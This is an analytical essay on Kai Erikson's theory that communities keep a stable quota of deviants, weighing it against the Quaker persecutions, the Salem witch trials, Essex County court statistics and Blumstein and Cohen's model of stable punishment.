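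The magistrates showed little curiosity about what Quakers believed. They recognised a Quaker by the hat he kept on in court and by his use of "thee" and "thou". When one prisoner suggested that they attend a Quaker meeting before calling it blasphemous, Major General Dennison replied that if Quakers met and said anything at all, the court could conclude that it was blasphemy. Erikson inferred that the Quakers' real offence was to live in the community without sharing its commitments, or what Durkheim called its collective conscience. The magistrates' concern with hats certainly looks more like defending a symbol than preventing harm. But they also had practical grievances, since some Quakers interrupted services and called the judges robbers, and all four of those executed had defied a sentence of banishment.

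Erikson usefully compared Massachusetts with Rhode Island, which had no law against Quakers. Rhode Island's government told Massachusetts in 1657 that Quakers were beginning to loathe the place because nobody there opposed them. He took this as evidence that a harsh law attracts offenders. But the comparison also creates a problem for his larger theory, because a neighbouring colony of English Protestants managed without punishing the kind of people Massachusetts hanged. He could reply that Rhode Island had made toleration its own distinguishing mark, so a Quaker there crossed no boundary. That seems right, but it means that the persecution came from the particular identity Massachusetts had chosen rather than from a general need for deviants.

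Erikson counted the campaign against the Quakers as a defeat for the colony's leaders, because local Quakers kept meeting and toleration became part of New England's heritage. The hangings had marked the boundary of acceptable conduct very publicly, but they had also won sympathy for the Quakers.

### Salem, 1692–1693

In the 1680s the Crown revoked the charter that the colony's government was based on and sent over an Anglican governor. A Boston mob put him in chains in 1689, and the settlers then waited to learn whether William III would restore the charter. They were also suing one another over land. The forest where the first settlers had imagined the devil no longer surrounded their towns. Erikson suggested that their grandchildren invented an invisible wilderness to replace it and found the devil among themselves.

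Early in 1692 several girls, aged between nine and twenty, were spending their afternoons with a slave named Tituba in the kitchen of Samuel Parris, the minister of Salem Village. Two of them began to have fits, others followed, and the local physician decided that they were bewitched. Pressed for names, the girls accused Tituba, a beggar called Sarah Good, and Sarah Osburne, who had been the subject of a local scandal. Tituba confessed and said there were many more witches. Soon the girls were accusing strangers. On a visit to Andover, they accused more than fifty people in a few hours. The justice of the peace there signed forty arrest warrants, then stopped signing them and became a suspect himself.

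A special court began work in June and convicted everyone it tried. It hanged nineteen people, and one man died under a pile of rocks because he refused to plead. At least two more died in prison.

Most of this depended on spectral evidence, which was testimony that the spectre of the accused had appeared to a victim and tormented her. The judges assumed that Satan could not take the shape of an innocent person, so they blamed John Proctor for a spectre that looked like him. One defendant answered from the Bible that a spirit had once appeared in the shape of the prophet Samuel, who was a saint. If she was right, a spectre proved nothing about the person it resembled. The other evidence was just as weak, because moles and spiteful neighbours were common, and almost anyone might stumble over the Lord's Prayer in a room full of screaming girls. The judges also accepted confessions, but they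 hanged nobody who had confessed.

Doubts grew as the girls accused more prominent people. They named Samuel Willard, a leading Boston minister, and then the wife of the governor, Sir William Phips. In October, Phips dismissed the special court. At that point 150 people were in custody and some 200 others had been accused. A new court admitted spectral evidence only in marginal cases, tried 52 people and acquitted 49 of them. Phips reprieved the other three, along with five whom the first court had condemned. He then emptied the jails and issued a general pardon.

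It is hard to say what limit anyone learned from the Salem trials. Nobody had tested the group's limits, unless some of the accused really did practise magic, and the two courts taught opposite lessons about the same conduct. Erikson could answer that deviance is a label, so the first court created witches by convicting people, whether or not anyone had practised magic. He could add that the reversal also set a limit, against hanging people for what a witness saw in a fit. But that limit applied to judges, and the colony's leading men reached it by arguing about evidence. Salem therefore gives stronger support to the hypothesis that anxious communities punish than to the claim that punishment makes their limits clear.

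### Dating a crisis without the trials

Erikson did have evidence of crisis from outside the trials. Winthrop lost the governorship three years running before he defeated Vane. Immigration all but stopped when the English Civil War began. In 1670 the colony's deputies listed its troubles and warned of the "utter devastation" of its churches.

But Erikson knew when the three waves of deviance had come before he looked for crises, and he found crises in nearly every period. He described a colony that was unsettled in the mid-1630s, cut off from England from the 1640s and alarmed for the thirty years before 1692. That leaves perhaps a dozen calm years out of 62. If four-fifths of the years were troubled, three waves starting at random times would all begin in troubled years about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

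Erikson also passed over shocks that set off no comparable wave. In 1665 the colony gave up the rule that only church members could vote, which had been an important part of the Puritan experiment. In 1675 it went to war with an Indian confederacy led by the man settlers called King Philip. Erikson put the peak of the "sense of impending doom" in 1686, six years before the witch trials. He might reply that such pressures build slowly, but unless he specifies how slowly, some earlier crisis can be found to explain any wave. A simpler explanation for the timing of the Quaker persecution is the Quakers' arrival. Uncertainty about identity may explain the ferocity of the response better than it explains the timing.

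Erikson's concession that wars can also mark a group's limits creates another problem. The colony was fighting the Pequot Indians in 1637, when some Boston men refused to serve because the chaplain "walked in a covenant of works", and the French and their Indian allies in 1692. If a war can replace a trial, Massachusetts least needed trials in those years. Erikson could argue that a war marks the line against foreigners while a trial marks the line among neighbours, but then a war is a poor substitute for a trial, and he conceded too much.

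In a fairer test, someone who knew nothing of the trials would date the crises in many communities, and someone else would then compare those dates with the court records. Later researchers have at least applied the idea to other cases, including a Soviet purge and lynching in Louisiana.

### Does the benefit explain the punishment?

Even if the trials gave the settlers a firmer sense of who they were, that benefit came afterwards, so it can explain the trials only if some mechanism connects the two. The magistrates might have punished people to draw a boundary. They might have punished people for other reasons, liked the result and done it again. Or communities that punished deviants might have outlasted those that did not.

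Erikson leaned towards the last of these. If Western culture has kept up a steady flow of deviants for centuries, he wrote, then strong forces must maintain the flow, because it helps the culture survive. He cautioned that this was not enough reason to call deviance "functional". He was right to be cautious, because things can persist without doing anyone any good, as diseases do. To show that deviance helps a culture survive, he needed examples of communities that fell apart for lack of deviants, and he gave none. He pointed instead to prisons, which have failed to reform convicts for so long that he suspected the public expected them to fail. But a government may also keep a bad prison because it has nothing better to replace it with.

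In the Antinomian case the magistrates left a record of their motives. Winthrop wrote that "two so opposite parties" could not live in one body without risking the ruin of the whole. Thomas Dudley, the deputy governor, complained that Hutchinson had "a potent party in the country", and he recalled German sectarians who had taken up arms because of their revelations. These men wanted to break up a faction that had already captured the colony's largest church and, for a year, its government. That motive is enough to explain the banishments, whether or not they also gave the colony a clearer identity.

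It is doubtful that punishing the Quakers benefited the group at all. Erikson reports that the punishments drove some settlers to persecute the Quakers more harshly and others to sympathize with them more, which is the reverse of the solidarity Durkheim described.

### Whose boundaries?

In 1637 most of Boston's church and the magistrates disagreed about where the community's limits lay, and the side with the votes and the guns prevailed. Erikson acknowledged this. He called the settlement of the dispute "a raw display of power", and he quoted Dennison's advice to some Quaker defendants: "We are the stronger, and so look to yourselves." He also recorded that Winthrop told Hutchinson the court did not mean to debate with "those of your sex". But he usually writes as if "the people of the Bay" had one set of limits and defended them together, and in his theory he treats the winners' boundary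 as the whole community's.

In *Ordering Principles*, Schweber examined 793 criminal cases from Massachusetts between 1629 and 1650 and ranked the punishments by severity. Schweber found that the threat an act posed to civil order accounted for its punishment better than the aims historians have variously attributed to the courts: enforcing religious orthodoxy, protecting a wealthy elite or upholding men's authority over women. Attacks on the political order generally drew heavier penalties than religious error or offences against property or social standing.

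This fits Erikson's view that the real charge against Hutchinson was sedition, and it counts against the simple explanation that rich men were protecting their property. It does not show that everyone shared the magistrates' idea of order, since a judge can apply his own party's principle sincerely and consistently. Schweber also set aside the great controversies, where the parties disagreed most openly, and lacked detailed biographies of the defendants, which might show whether well-connected people fared better than others for the same act.

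The best defence of Erikson here is to give up part of his claim. Even when rulers impose the limits, everyone else needs to know where they lie, and public trials can teach them. But it doesn't follow that the community as a whole benefits, and the 58 people in Boston who had to hand over their weapons would probably have said that it didn't.

### Rival explanations of Salem

Erikson's account of Salem relies heavily on Marion Starkey's *The Devil in Massachusetts*, which stressed hysteria. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Salem Witch Trials*, academic historians had avoided the subject for a generation, partly because Perry Miller thought it beneath the Puritans he admired. Most of the explanations that now compete with Erikson's appeared after his book.

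Paul Boyer and Stephen Nissenbaum complained in *1692*, the opening chapter of their *Salem Possessed* (1974), that the Salem witchcraft episode was so familiar as drama that nobody had researched it seriously. They looked for its causes in local conflict. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the farmers of Salem Village resented their dependence on Salem Town, a prosperous port that still controlled most of the Village's affairs. Villagers on the southeastern side had reason to welcome the Town's commerce because they had better land and easy access to the market, but others stood to lose by it.

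A feud of this kind can explain why some villagers were ready to believe the worst of others, but not the accusations in Andover, where the girls did not know the people they accused, or why judges from outside the Village believed the girls. Erikson's account explains these better because he asked why a whole colony took the accusations seriously.

Mary Beth Norton's *In the Devil's Snare* (2002) is a more serious challenge. The Christian Century's reviewer reports that she connected the trials with nearly twenty years of bloody conflict with the French and Indians, especially on the coast of Maine. *Coming to Terms with the Salem Witch Trials* describes accusations that combined terror of Indians and French Catholics with a new fear of subversion at home. Erikson wrote that the devil no longer took the shape of hostile Indians, since most of them had retreated inland "for the moment". He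 underrated the war, even though he quotes a passage in which Cotton Mather lists the settlers killed by Indians just before turning to the witches.

Norton's argument may nevertheless be the best support yet for Erikson's hypothesis. Erikson had named new adversaries as one possible source of a boundary crisis, and a war can be documented without relying on the witch trials. But the war also provides a simpler motive for the accusations. People who have seen neighbours killed, and who believe that the devil is helping the killers, will look for his agents at home even if they have no doubts about their own identity. To separate the two explanations, a historian could ask whether the accusations followed bad news from the frontier or bad news about the charter, and whether accusers and judges had personal ties to the places under attack.

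Another theory is that ergot, a poisonous fungus that grows on rye, caused the girls' convulsions. Spanos (1983), in *Ergotism and the Salem Witch Panic*, examined the arguments from the weather, the victims' ages and their symptoms, and rejected all three. He treated the crisis as a social and political drama that made sense within the Puritans' worldview. Erikson was trying to explain the verdicts, which ergot could hardly have caused even if it had caused the convulsions.

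John Demos objected to studying Salem alone. A review in the Virginia Quarterly Review quotes him describing witchcraft as "part of the regular business of life in premodern times". This could count against a theory that ties witches to moments of crisis, but Erikson had anticipated it. He noted that New England had executed only five or six witches before 1692, though there was never a shortage of accusations. In 1674 a man told the Essex County court that he had dealt with Satan, and the magistrates sent him away because his story seemed "inconsistent with truth". People suspected their neighbours decade after decade, but the authorities responded differently in 1692, and any explanation of Salem has to account for that change.

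### How permanent was the label?

Erikson's last theme is how societies move people into and out of deviant roles. Some societies set aside festival days on which everyone may break the rules. Others expect the young to misbehave and to stop when they come of age. A few have clubs whose members are supposed to flout convention. Modern Western societies hold a solemn ceremony to turn someone into a convict or a mental patient, but hardly any ceremony to turn him back. His neighbours stay wary, he finds few other roles open to him, and he may well offend again, which seems to prove the neighbours right. Erikson calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term he took from the sociologist Robert Merton.

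He traced the American version to predestination. If God had sorted the saved from the damned before they were born, a man's conduct could not change his fate, though it might hint at it. A persistent offender was probably damned, so there was little point in trying to reform him. Courts branded such people, cropped their ears or banished them, and the mark stayed with them for life. Puritans still held the offender responsible, reasoning that he had freely consented to the part God had written for him. They wanted him to repent even on the scaffold, when it could change nothing, because by repenting he agreed that the rule was right.

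Erikson saw the same outlook in the prison that opened at Auburn, New York, early in the nineteenth century. Its warden, Elam Lynds, told the French visitor Alexis de Tocqueville that he did not believe in the complete reform of grown men and aimed only at habits of obedience and work. Quakers had planned a rival prison in Philadelphia, which kept each convict alone to reflect and find his better self. American states mostly copied Auburn, while European governments copied Philadelphia. Erikson thought that the Puritan view of human nature helped to explain the difference. But he also mentions that prisoners' labour paid most of Auburn's running costs, and this might persuade a legislature whatever its members' religious beliefs.

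The Puritan courts were more forgiving than the theory implies. Schweber found that they were always ready to let an offender repent, retract his words or repair the damage, and then to remove the stigma. They punished the obstinate most harshly. The rejection of Hutchinson's repentance fits Erikson's account, but John Cotton, whose teaching she claimed to follow, announced that he had seen his error and then helped prosecute her. At Salem, confessing to witchcraft was the surest way to stay alive. Erikson acknowledged that judges often softened a sentence after a touching confession, and he claimed only that past some point they gave a person up as lost. The Quakers of Essex County had been well past that point, but after the persecution ended they hardly ever appeared in the county court for any other kind of offense.

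## Counting offenders in the Essex County court, 1651–1680

Between 1651 and 1680 the Essex County court convicted a few dozen Quakers several hundred times. By Erikson's count, the share of offenders in the county's population hardly changed during this period. He offered this as evidence that a community has something like a fixed quota of deviants, and it is the only statistical evidence in his book.

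### Why a court might keep its numbers up

Limited capacity sets a maximum on the number of people a community can punish, but the inverted Parkinson's law also requires a minimum. Erikson thought that if the police suppressed most present crimes and doctors cured most present mental disorders, they would turn to other conduct, some of which nobody had called deviant before.

He also thought that officials aim to keep crime at a familiar level, not to abolish it. He noted that many judges give harsher sentences when crime seems to be rising and milder ones when it does not, and he borrowed George Bernard Shaw's remark that a society really intent on suppressing crime would punish every offender as severely as it could. Neither point is strong, because a judge who wanted no crime at all might still save his harshest sentences for years when crime seemed to be rising, since prisons cost money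 and needless severity is unjust.

The earlier town of 10,000 people shows what the mechanism implies. Suppose the town has *N* inhabitants and its court can handle *C* offenders a year. If the court always fills its places, the threshold for punishment settles at

*t* = *m* + *s* Φ⁻¹(1 − *C*/*N*),

where *m* and *s* are again the mean and standard deviation of people's scores. With *C* = 228 the threshold is 2. If average conduct improves by one point, the threshold drops by one point too, and the town still punishes 228 people. This is the exact adjustment that Durkheim's reasoning about saints gave no grounds to expect, so the argument from capacity does real work.

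But a limit on court capacity would hold only the number of offenders steady, and the rate would still change with the population. If the town doubles in size and its court does not grow, the court will still punish 228 people, and the rate will fall by half. The rate stays level only if the courts and constables grow in step with the population. Erikson gave no figures for constables or court sittings in Essex, so his evidence concerns the outcome, and we can only infer the mechanism.

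### The records and the two rates

The county court, which served the northeast corner of Massachusetts, first sat in 1636. Erikson started his count in 1651 because by then the court had a clear jurisdiction of its own. He stopped in 1680, two years before the surviving records end. He sorted the convictions into seven groups: offences against the church, contempt of authority, fornication, disturbing the peace, crimes against property, crimes against persons, and everything else.

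He assumed, with some reason, that these records contain nearly all the deviance that anyone in the county officially recognised. By his estimate, the colony's higher court, the Court of Assistants, took about one Essex case a year, and the churches of Essex tried only 29 offences between 1630 and 1689. The county court also dealt with matters that no modern court would hear. It ordered John Haverill to move in with "some orderly family" because he was living alone. Parents and masters must have punished much misconduct at home, but its absence from the records matters less here than it would in a study of behaviour, because the constancy claim concerns what the community recognises.

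Erikson then grouped the years into six five-year periods and calculated two rates. The conviction rate was the number of convictions per 100 inhabitants in a period. For the offender rate, he counted each convicted person once per period, however many convictions that person had, so someone convicted in two periods was counted in both.

| Period | Population | Convictions | Per 100 | Offenders | Per 100 | Offenders per 100, without Quakers |
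|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1651–55 | 4,500 | 190 | 4.22 | 161 | 3.60 | 3.56 |
| 1656–60 | 5,200 | 275 | 5.29 | 182 | 3.50 | 2.63 |
| 1661–65 | 6,100 | 394 | 6.46 | 222 | 3.64 | 2.89 |
| 1666–70 | 7,300 | 393 | 5.38 | 257 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 1671–75 | 8,900 | 391 | 4.38 | 324 | 3.64 | 3.61 |
| 1676–80 | 7,500 | 311 | 4.15 | 269 | 3.58 | 3.56 |

The conviction rate rose by half and then fell back to its starting level, while the offender rate stayed between 3.50 and 3.64.

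### Who made room for the Quakers?

Erikson identified 51 people in the records as probable Quakers. Together they had 383 convictions, 364 of them for offences against the church, mostly staying away from services. Without them, the conviction rate would have dipped in those years instead of bulging, to 3.46 per 100 in 1661–65.

The offender rate dips further when Quakers are excluded. Erikson's rates imply that about 45 Quakers were among the offenders in 1656–60, 46 in 1661–65 and 28 in 1666–70. In the other three periods, when there were hardly any Quaker offenders, everyone else offended at a combined rate of 3.58 per 100. At that rate, there would have been about 186 non-Quaker offenders in 1656–60, but there were only 137, a shortfall of about 49. The shortfalls in the next two periods were about 42 and 32. In all three periods, the shortfall is close to the number of Quaker offenders.

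Erikson considered whether the Quakers were troublemakers by temperament who would have ended up in court anyway. He rejected this because they had almost no record of other offences before or after the persecution. He thought it more likely that they had taken the place of other people in court, and suggested several ways this could have happened. The court may have been so alarmed by the Quakers that it overlooked matters it would normally have pursued. Or the Quakers may have caused so much noise and drama that other potential offenders felt less inclined to challenge the authorities. He also mentioned shifting definitions of deviance, and did not choose among these explanations.

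His own breakdown of offences supports the view that the court was distracted. Convictions for fornication fell from 0.78 per 100 in 1651–55 to 0.44 in 1661–65, then rose to 1.02 by 1676–80. Many of these cases began when a baby was born outside marriage or too soon after the wedding. The quarrel with the Quakers over hats and church attendance probably did not make such births rarer. It seems more likely that busy magistrates checked the dates less carefully. Crimes against persons and property did not fall in the same way. They were 0.87 per 100 in the first period and 1.02 at the height of the Quaker troubles, as one would expect if the court let minor matters go and kept up with serious ones.

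The remainder fell the most, though, from 1.29 to 0.67 per 100. This group includes the many cases in which the clerk did not record the offence, so nobody can tell what kind of conduct the court had stopped punishing.

### Offenders or cases?

The argument from capacity concerns how much work constables and courts can do. A man convicted seven times takes up far more of their time than a man convicted once, so if their capacity limits anything, it should limit the number of cases rather than the number of offenders. The conviction rate is the better measure of cases, and it did not stay constant.

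Erikson noted that the court tried almost twice as many cases at the height of the Quaker crisis as before or after, and conceded that the relationship between deviance and the courts' capacity could not be simple. But a court that could double its caseload within ten years was not working near its limit, so it could have dealt with both the Quakers and the missing offenders.

He was also wrong about what happened afterwards. The court recorded 394 convictions in 1661–65, 393 in 1666–70 and 391 in 1671–75, when only four were of Quakers. These figures could support an inverted Parkinson's law, in which a court expands to deal with a heresy and, once the heresy fades, keeps up the same pace by convicting other people. The steady total fits this explanation because a court's capacity should determine the number of convictions, not the rate per resident.

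The level run is weak evidence because nobody predicted it and it ends in the last period, with 311 convictions. Counting either persons or convictions, as either numbers or rates, gives four series in which to look for a level stretch. Erikson had not decided in advance whether to count persons or convictions. He reported both rates openly, but he tied the constancy claim to the one that stayed level only after seeing them.

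### A closer fit than chance would give

The offender rate is suspiciously steady. Even if everyone in Essex had the same small chance of a conviction in every period, the number of offenders would vary a little by luck, just as a hundred tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly fifty heads. Erikson did not check how much variation to expect, but it is easy to calculate from his figures.

Over the six periods there were 1,415 offenders in a combined population of 39,500, or 3.58 per 100. At that rate, the expected counts for the six periods are about 161, 186, 219, 262, 319 and 269. The actual counts were 161, 182, 222, 257, 324 and 269. The largest difference between the expected and actual counts is about five people, although chance alone should produce typical differences of 12 to 16.

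The chi-square statistic combines the misses into one number. For each period one squares the difference between the actual and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E* ≈ 0.32.

With six periods and one overall rate estimated from the data, there are five degrees of freedom, so chance would give a value of about 5 on average, and 0.32 or less only about three times in a thousand. A value this low is probably even less likely than that, because couples, drinking companions and whole Quaker meetings end up in court together, which makes counts vary more than independent events would.

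Statisticians call this pattern underdispersion. *Modeling Latent Underdispersion with Discrete Order Statistics* (2025) describes it as hard to diagnose and the processes that produce it as still under study. The best-known case of data that fit too well is Gregor Mendel's pea experiments. In 1936, as Pires and Branco (2010) recount in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, the statistician Ronald Fisher added up the chi-squares for all of Mendel's results. He got about 42 where chance would give 84, and put the probability of a closer fit at 7 in 100,000. Fisher concluded that somebody, perhaps an assistant who knew what Mendel hoped to find, had falsified most of the data. Pires and Branco think unconscious bias is enough to explain the fit. Fisher himself had suggested as a student that Mendel might have classified doubtful plants in favour of his theory.

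One possible explanation for the Essex figures is that Erikson was right. A community that kept to a quota would show less variation than chance would produce, because each extra offender would displace another. The small chi-square therefore doesn't count against him by itself. It does mean that something other than chance kept the numbers steady, but there are more ordinary possible explanations than a quota.

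Repeat offenders make the counts resemble each other more than independent counts would, because the same people turn up in successive periods. The six counts add up to 1,415, but the court convicted only 1,369 different people in 1641–82, so some people appear in more than one count. The 51 Quakers alone account for about 125 of the total. But this effect is too weak to explain much. Even if half of the offenders in each period had also offended in all the others, which is surely far too many, the probability of such a close fit would rise only to about 0.014.

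Doubtful names affect the count of offenders but not the count of convictions. Puritan clerks spelled names inconsistently, and Francis Usselton's appears in at least fourteen forms. Erikson had to decide whether Edwin and Edward Batter were two men or one, and he said in an appendix that he had relied heavily on his own judgement and had certainly made mistakes. He also worried about fathers and sons who shared a name. Such confusions change the result only when they occur within the same five-year period, because he counted people afresh in each period.

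The population figures are the weakest part. No one took a census, so Erikson relied on estimates for the whole colony that the antiquarian Joseph Felt published in 1845, and filled in the years between them by assuming steady growth. He estimated the county's share from how the General Court divided its levies of men and money among the towns. Essex supplied 29 per cent in 1645, 25 per cent in 1675 and 18 per cent in 1685. For the last period he also had to allow for the destruction of King Philip's War, and wrote that he had "simply made a guess". He assumed that the colony did not grow between 1673 and 1678, and that the Essex share in 1678 was 21 per cent.

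Random errors in these figures would normally make the rates look less steady. But the result is sensitive to Erikson's guess at the Essex share in 1678. A straight line between the levies of 1675 and 1685 puts that share at about 23 per cent, which gives the county some 8,160 people instead of 7,500 and lowers the last offender rate from 3.58 to about 3.3. Chi-square rises to 1.8, and chance would produce a fit at least that close about one time in eight, so the precision is no longer remarkable. Erikson chose the lower figure because he believed that the county's share fell sharply after the war, not gradually. There is no sign that he adjusted it to suit his theory, and he printed his working. But since this one assumption can move a rate by three-tenths of a point, differences of a tenth are weak evidence.

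The counts still support a rougher claim, that the share of people convicted did not change much in thirty years. They also still support a dip in convictions among non-Quakers. The same test gives the six non-Quaker counts a chi-square of about 15.7, and chance would produce a value at least that large less than one time in a hundred. The dip is in the middle of the series, away from the years that involve the guess about the war. But the inverted Parkinson's law requires both that other convictions fell when the Quakers arrived and that they would have risen if the county had run short of offenders, and this single episode is evidence only for the first.

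### Other counts from the colonies

Two later studies of the same court concern particular offences. Robert St. George, in *“Heated” Speech and Literacy in Seventeenth-Century New England*, counted its cases of slander, cursing, threats, sedition and similar offences, and found 259 in 1640–50, 165 in 1651–60, 197 in 1661–70 and 235 in 1671–80. He called the fall relative to population dramatic. With Erikson's population figures, and a similar estimate of about 3,400 people for the 1640s, the rate fell from about 7 cases per 100 people in a decade to 3.4, and then to 2.9.

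Most of that fall came before Erikson's starting date. If he had begun ten years earlier, he would have had to explain why the county suddenly took so much less notice of angry words. He might have answered that other offences took their place, and his totals suggest that they could have. They leave 428 convictions for 1641–50 and 1681–82 combined. If convictions in 1681–82 continued at the rate of the late 1670s, there were about 300 in the 1640s, or some 4.5 per 100 in five years, which is close to the later figures. St. George's count also includes civil suits, in which one neighbour sought damages from another. These fell throughout, while criminal cases recovered after the 1650s. The count therefore shows how much the court's interest in one kind of offence could change, but not whether the total changed.

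Pruett (2011), in *Shifting Concerns*, a student paper from the University of Tennessee, found 36 fornication cases in the same records for the 1650s and about 110 for the 1670s. Pruett allowed that population growth might explain the increase, but on Erikson's figures the county's population grew by only about 70 per cent between the two decades, while the cases tripled. The court had more than half of these offenders whipped in the 1650s, but fewer than a tenth in the 1670s. Most of the others paid a fine or had the choice of paying one.

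This makes capacity harder to measure. A fine takes less effort than a whipping and brings in money, so a court that switches to fines can punish more people with the same staff. To estimate how many offenders Essex could punish, we would need to know which punishments the court intended to use, as well as the number of constables and court days.

In *Crime and Social Control in Provincial Massachusetts*, Flaherty (1981) studied the eighteenth-century records of the Superior Court, which tried serious crimes for the whole province. Prosecutions fell from 12.5 per 100,000 people in 1725 to 9.2 in 1745, while convictions rose slightly, from 4.7 to 5.3. Again, one measure was steadier than the other, but this time it was convictions.

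His figures for minor offences in Middlesex County are more useful, because they show what a court did when its usual cases declined. It dealt with 206 offences in 1720–24 and 120 in 1740–44, although the population of the province grew by about two-thirds between 1725 and 1745. Fornication cases dropped from about 129 to 34, while the later period had about 31 cases of a new offence, killing wild deer. The deer cases look like an example of what Erikson had predicted, that idle officials would turn to a new target, but they offset only a third of the drop in fornication cases, and the total still fell by more than 40 per cent.

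Flaherty notes that lawsuits in the Middlesex court of Common Pleas grew from about 7 to 75 per session over the same half-century. When the Superior Court sat in the county in January 1742, it had 104 new civil cases and three criminal prosecutions, none of which went to trial. Erikson's argument depends on courts using spare capacity to find more deviants, but in Middlesex civil suits took up the courts' time.

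The closest thing to a repeat of the Essex count comes from Plymouth Colony, the smaller Puritan settlement to the south. In its records from 1633 to 1679, the amount of deviance changed over time. Plymouth's courts were much newer at the start of this series than Essex's were at the start of Erikson's, so some of the change may come from institutions that were still taking shape. But if deviance holds steady only once courts are established, the constancy does not apply to communities in general. Plymouth is a better test than Essex in one respect, because its figures cover a whole society rather than one county.

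Erikson wrote in his preface that the chapter on Essex computes crime rates "in order to test the notion" of a stable number of offenders, but in the chapter itself he disclaimed any such test. He admitted that he had only "thin strands of evidence" for a large theory, and concluded only that the offender rate seemed to have been quite stable in one region during one period. If other communities showed the same pattern, he wrote, sociologists would have to consider whether societies somehow "need" their quotas of deviation.

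## Imprisonment rates and the theory of stable punishment

Seven years after *Wayward Puritans*, Blumstein and Cohen (1973) extended Erikson's idea from one county court to national prison systems. In *A Theory of the Stability of Punishment*, they argued that a society imposes a roughly constant amount of punishment even when the amount of crime changes. They had 41 years of figures for the United States and 85 for Norway, while Erikson had six five-year periods. The American imprisonment rate had stayed within a fairly narrow band for four decades, but soon after the paper appeared, it began climbing to more than four times its old average.

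### From constant crime to constant punishment

Because nobody can count how much crime occurs, Blumstein and Cohen gave up the claim that its level is constant. Many victims never go to the police, drug use seldom has a victim who could report it, and officials ignore some of the offences they know about. Durkheim and Erikson had also both identified crimes by the reaction to them. Blumstein and Cohen concluded that the two men had been writing about punished acts all along, and that researchers should therefore measure punishment.

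This is a fair reading of Erikson, whose claim that deviance stays constant covers only the deviance a community recognises. It is less fair to Durkheim, who thought French crime had quadrupled within a century and did not propose a fixed quantity of punishment either.

The new claim also differs from Erikson's. He counted people, whereas the total amount of punishment depends on both how many people the courts convict and how severely they punish each one. A society could convict half as many people, double each sentence and still impose the same total.

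### The threshold model

Blumstein and Cohen imagined everyone's conduct on a single scale, from compulsively moral at one end to severely criminal at the other. Total punishment, α, is then

α = ∫ *g*(*x*) *C*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*, for all *x* above *B*₀.

- *x* is a point on the scale of conduct.
- *f*(*x*) is the distribution of conduct, which gives the share of the population near each point.
- *B*₀ is the threshold beyond which society punishes.
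- *C*(*x*) is the rate at which the authorities arrest and convict people who behave at level *x*.
- *g*(*x*) is the severity of the punishment those people can expect, which rises with *x*.

The integral adds up the punishment of everyone beyond the threshold. The theory is that α stays constant in a given society during a relatively stable period. If conduct improves, α falls for a while, and then society lowers *B*₀ or punishes more severely until α returns to its old level. If conduct gets worse, society can raise *B*₀, convict fewer people or shorten their sentences.

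The example of the town of 10,000 people used only the distribution and the threshold. When average conduct improved by one standard deviation, the share punished fell from 2.28 to 0.13 per cent unless the threshold came down by the same amount. With the other two terms included, society can also restore the old total by changing *C* or *g*. Suppose that *C* is the same for all offenders and that *g* is the number of years each convict spends in prison. Multiplying the number of people past the threshold by *C* and *g* then gives the number in prison at any one time.

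| | People beyond the threshold, per 100,000 | Share imprisoned each year | Average stay | Prisoners per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,275 | 5% | 1 year | 114 |
| Conduct improves, nothing else changes | 135 | 5% | 1 year | 7 |
| Conduct improves, threshold falls | 2,275 | 5% | 1 year | 114 |
| Conduct improves, courts imprison more offenders for longer | 135 | 50% | 1.7 years | 115 |

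The imprisonment rate in the last row is almost the same as before, though the town has not criminalized anything new. Each year it sends about 68 people per 100,000 inhabitants to prison, down from 114. Someone who saw only the final column could not tell this town from one that had begun to punish small faults, or from one where nothing had changed.

Real conduct varies in many ways at once, so Blumstein and Cohen also wrote a version with a separate threshold for each kind of offence. A society can then relax its rules on gambling while keeping its rule on murder. They expected most of the adjustment to involve victimless offences, which officials have the most freedom to ignore.

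Upper and lower limits on punishment could explain why α stays constant. There is an upper limit because punishment costs money and takes people out of work, and because a society that brands too many of its members as criminals may turn them against it. Blumstein, Cohen and Nagin (1977) added the lower limit in *The Dynamics of a Homeostatic Punishment Process*. They argued that a society that punishes too few people does not express its values clearly enough, so people press for stricter enforcement. They thought the number of prison cells could not explain why a falling imprisonment rate tends to rise again.

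The argument from court capacity lacked such a minimum. Blumstein and colleagues had one, but they took it from Durkheim and Erikson without checking it. They had no evidence, for instance, that Norwegians were less sure of their values in years when fewer people were in prison.

### Three level series

They measured punishment by the imprisonment rate, the number of prisoners per 100,000 people.

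| Country | Years | Average rate | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1930–1970 | 110.2 | 8.9 | 8% |
| Norway | 1880–1964 | 52.5 | 8.2 | 16% |
| Canada | 1880–1959 | 42.5 | 6.1 | 14% |

The three countries' imprisonment rates are not strictly comparable. The Canadian rate is per 100,000 people aged 16 or over, and the typical Norwegian prisoner served less than two months, while American and Canadian prisons mostly held people sentenced to a year or more. Blumstein and Cohen suggested that Norway's rate was lower partly because its people were more alike, but this explanation is little more than a guess.

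The American rate peaked at 131.5 in 1940 and fell to its lowest point, 95.5, in 1945, when many people likely to be imprisoned were in the armed forces. Leaving out 1938–1945 reduces the standard deviation to 5.9. Blumstein and Cohen gave both figures, but they chose which years to leave out after seeing the data. The country's population grew by more than half over the whole period, so a rate that stayed near 110 still needs some explanation.

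Part of the explanation may be that prison populations change slowly. Where sentences are long, many of this year's prisoners were there last year too, so the rate can't jump about much. A stronger test is whether the rate returns to its average after moving away. Blumstein and colleagues found that one kind of equation described all three countries:

*r*ₜ = δ + φ₁*r*ₜ₋₁ + φ₂*r*ₜ₋₂ + εₜ.

Here *r*ₜ is the rate in year *t*, δ is a constant, φ₁ and φ₂ are the weights on the two previous years, and εₜ is a random disturbance. For the United States, φ₁ was 1.42 and φ₂ was −0.63. If the rate has been 10 points above its average for two years running, the equation predicts that it will be 7.9 points above average the next year, then 4.9, then 2.0, and then slightly below average. The rate therefore swings around a fixed level, with a full cycle of about 11 years in the United States, 16 in Canada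 and 25 in Norway.

This is better evidence than a small standard deviation, because it describes the rate returning to its average. But 41 years contain only a few such swings, and in short series this method tends to show some pull towards the average even when there is none.

### Law-abiders, criminals and prisoners

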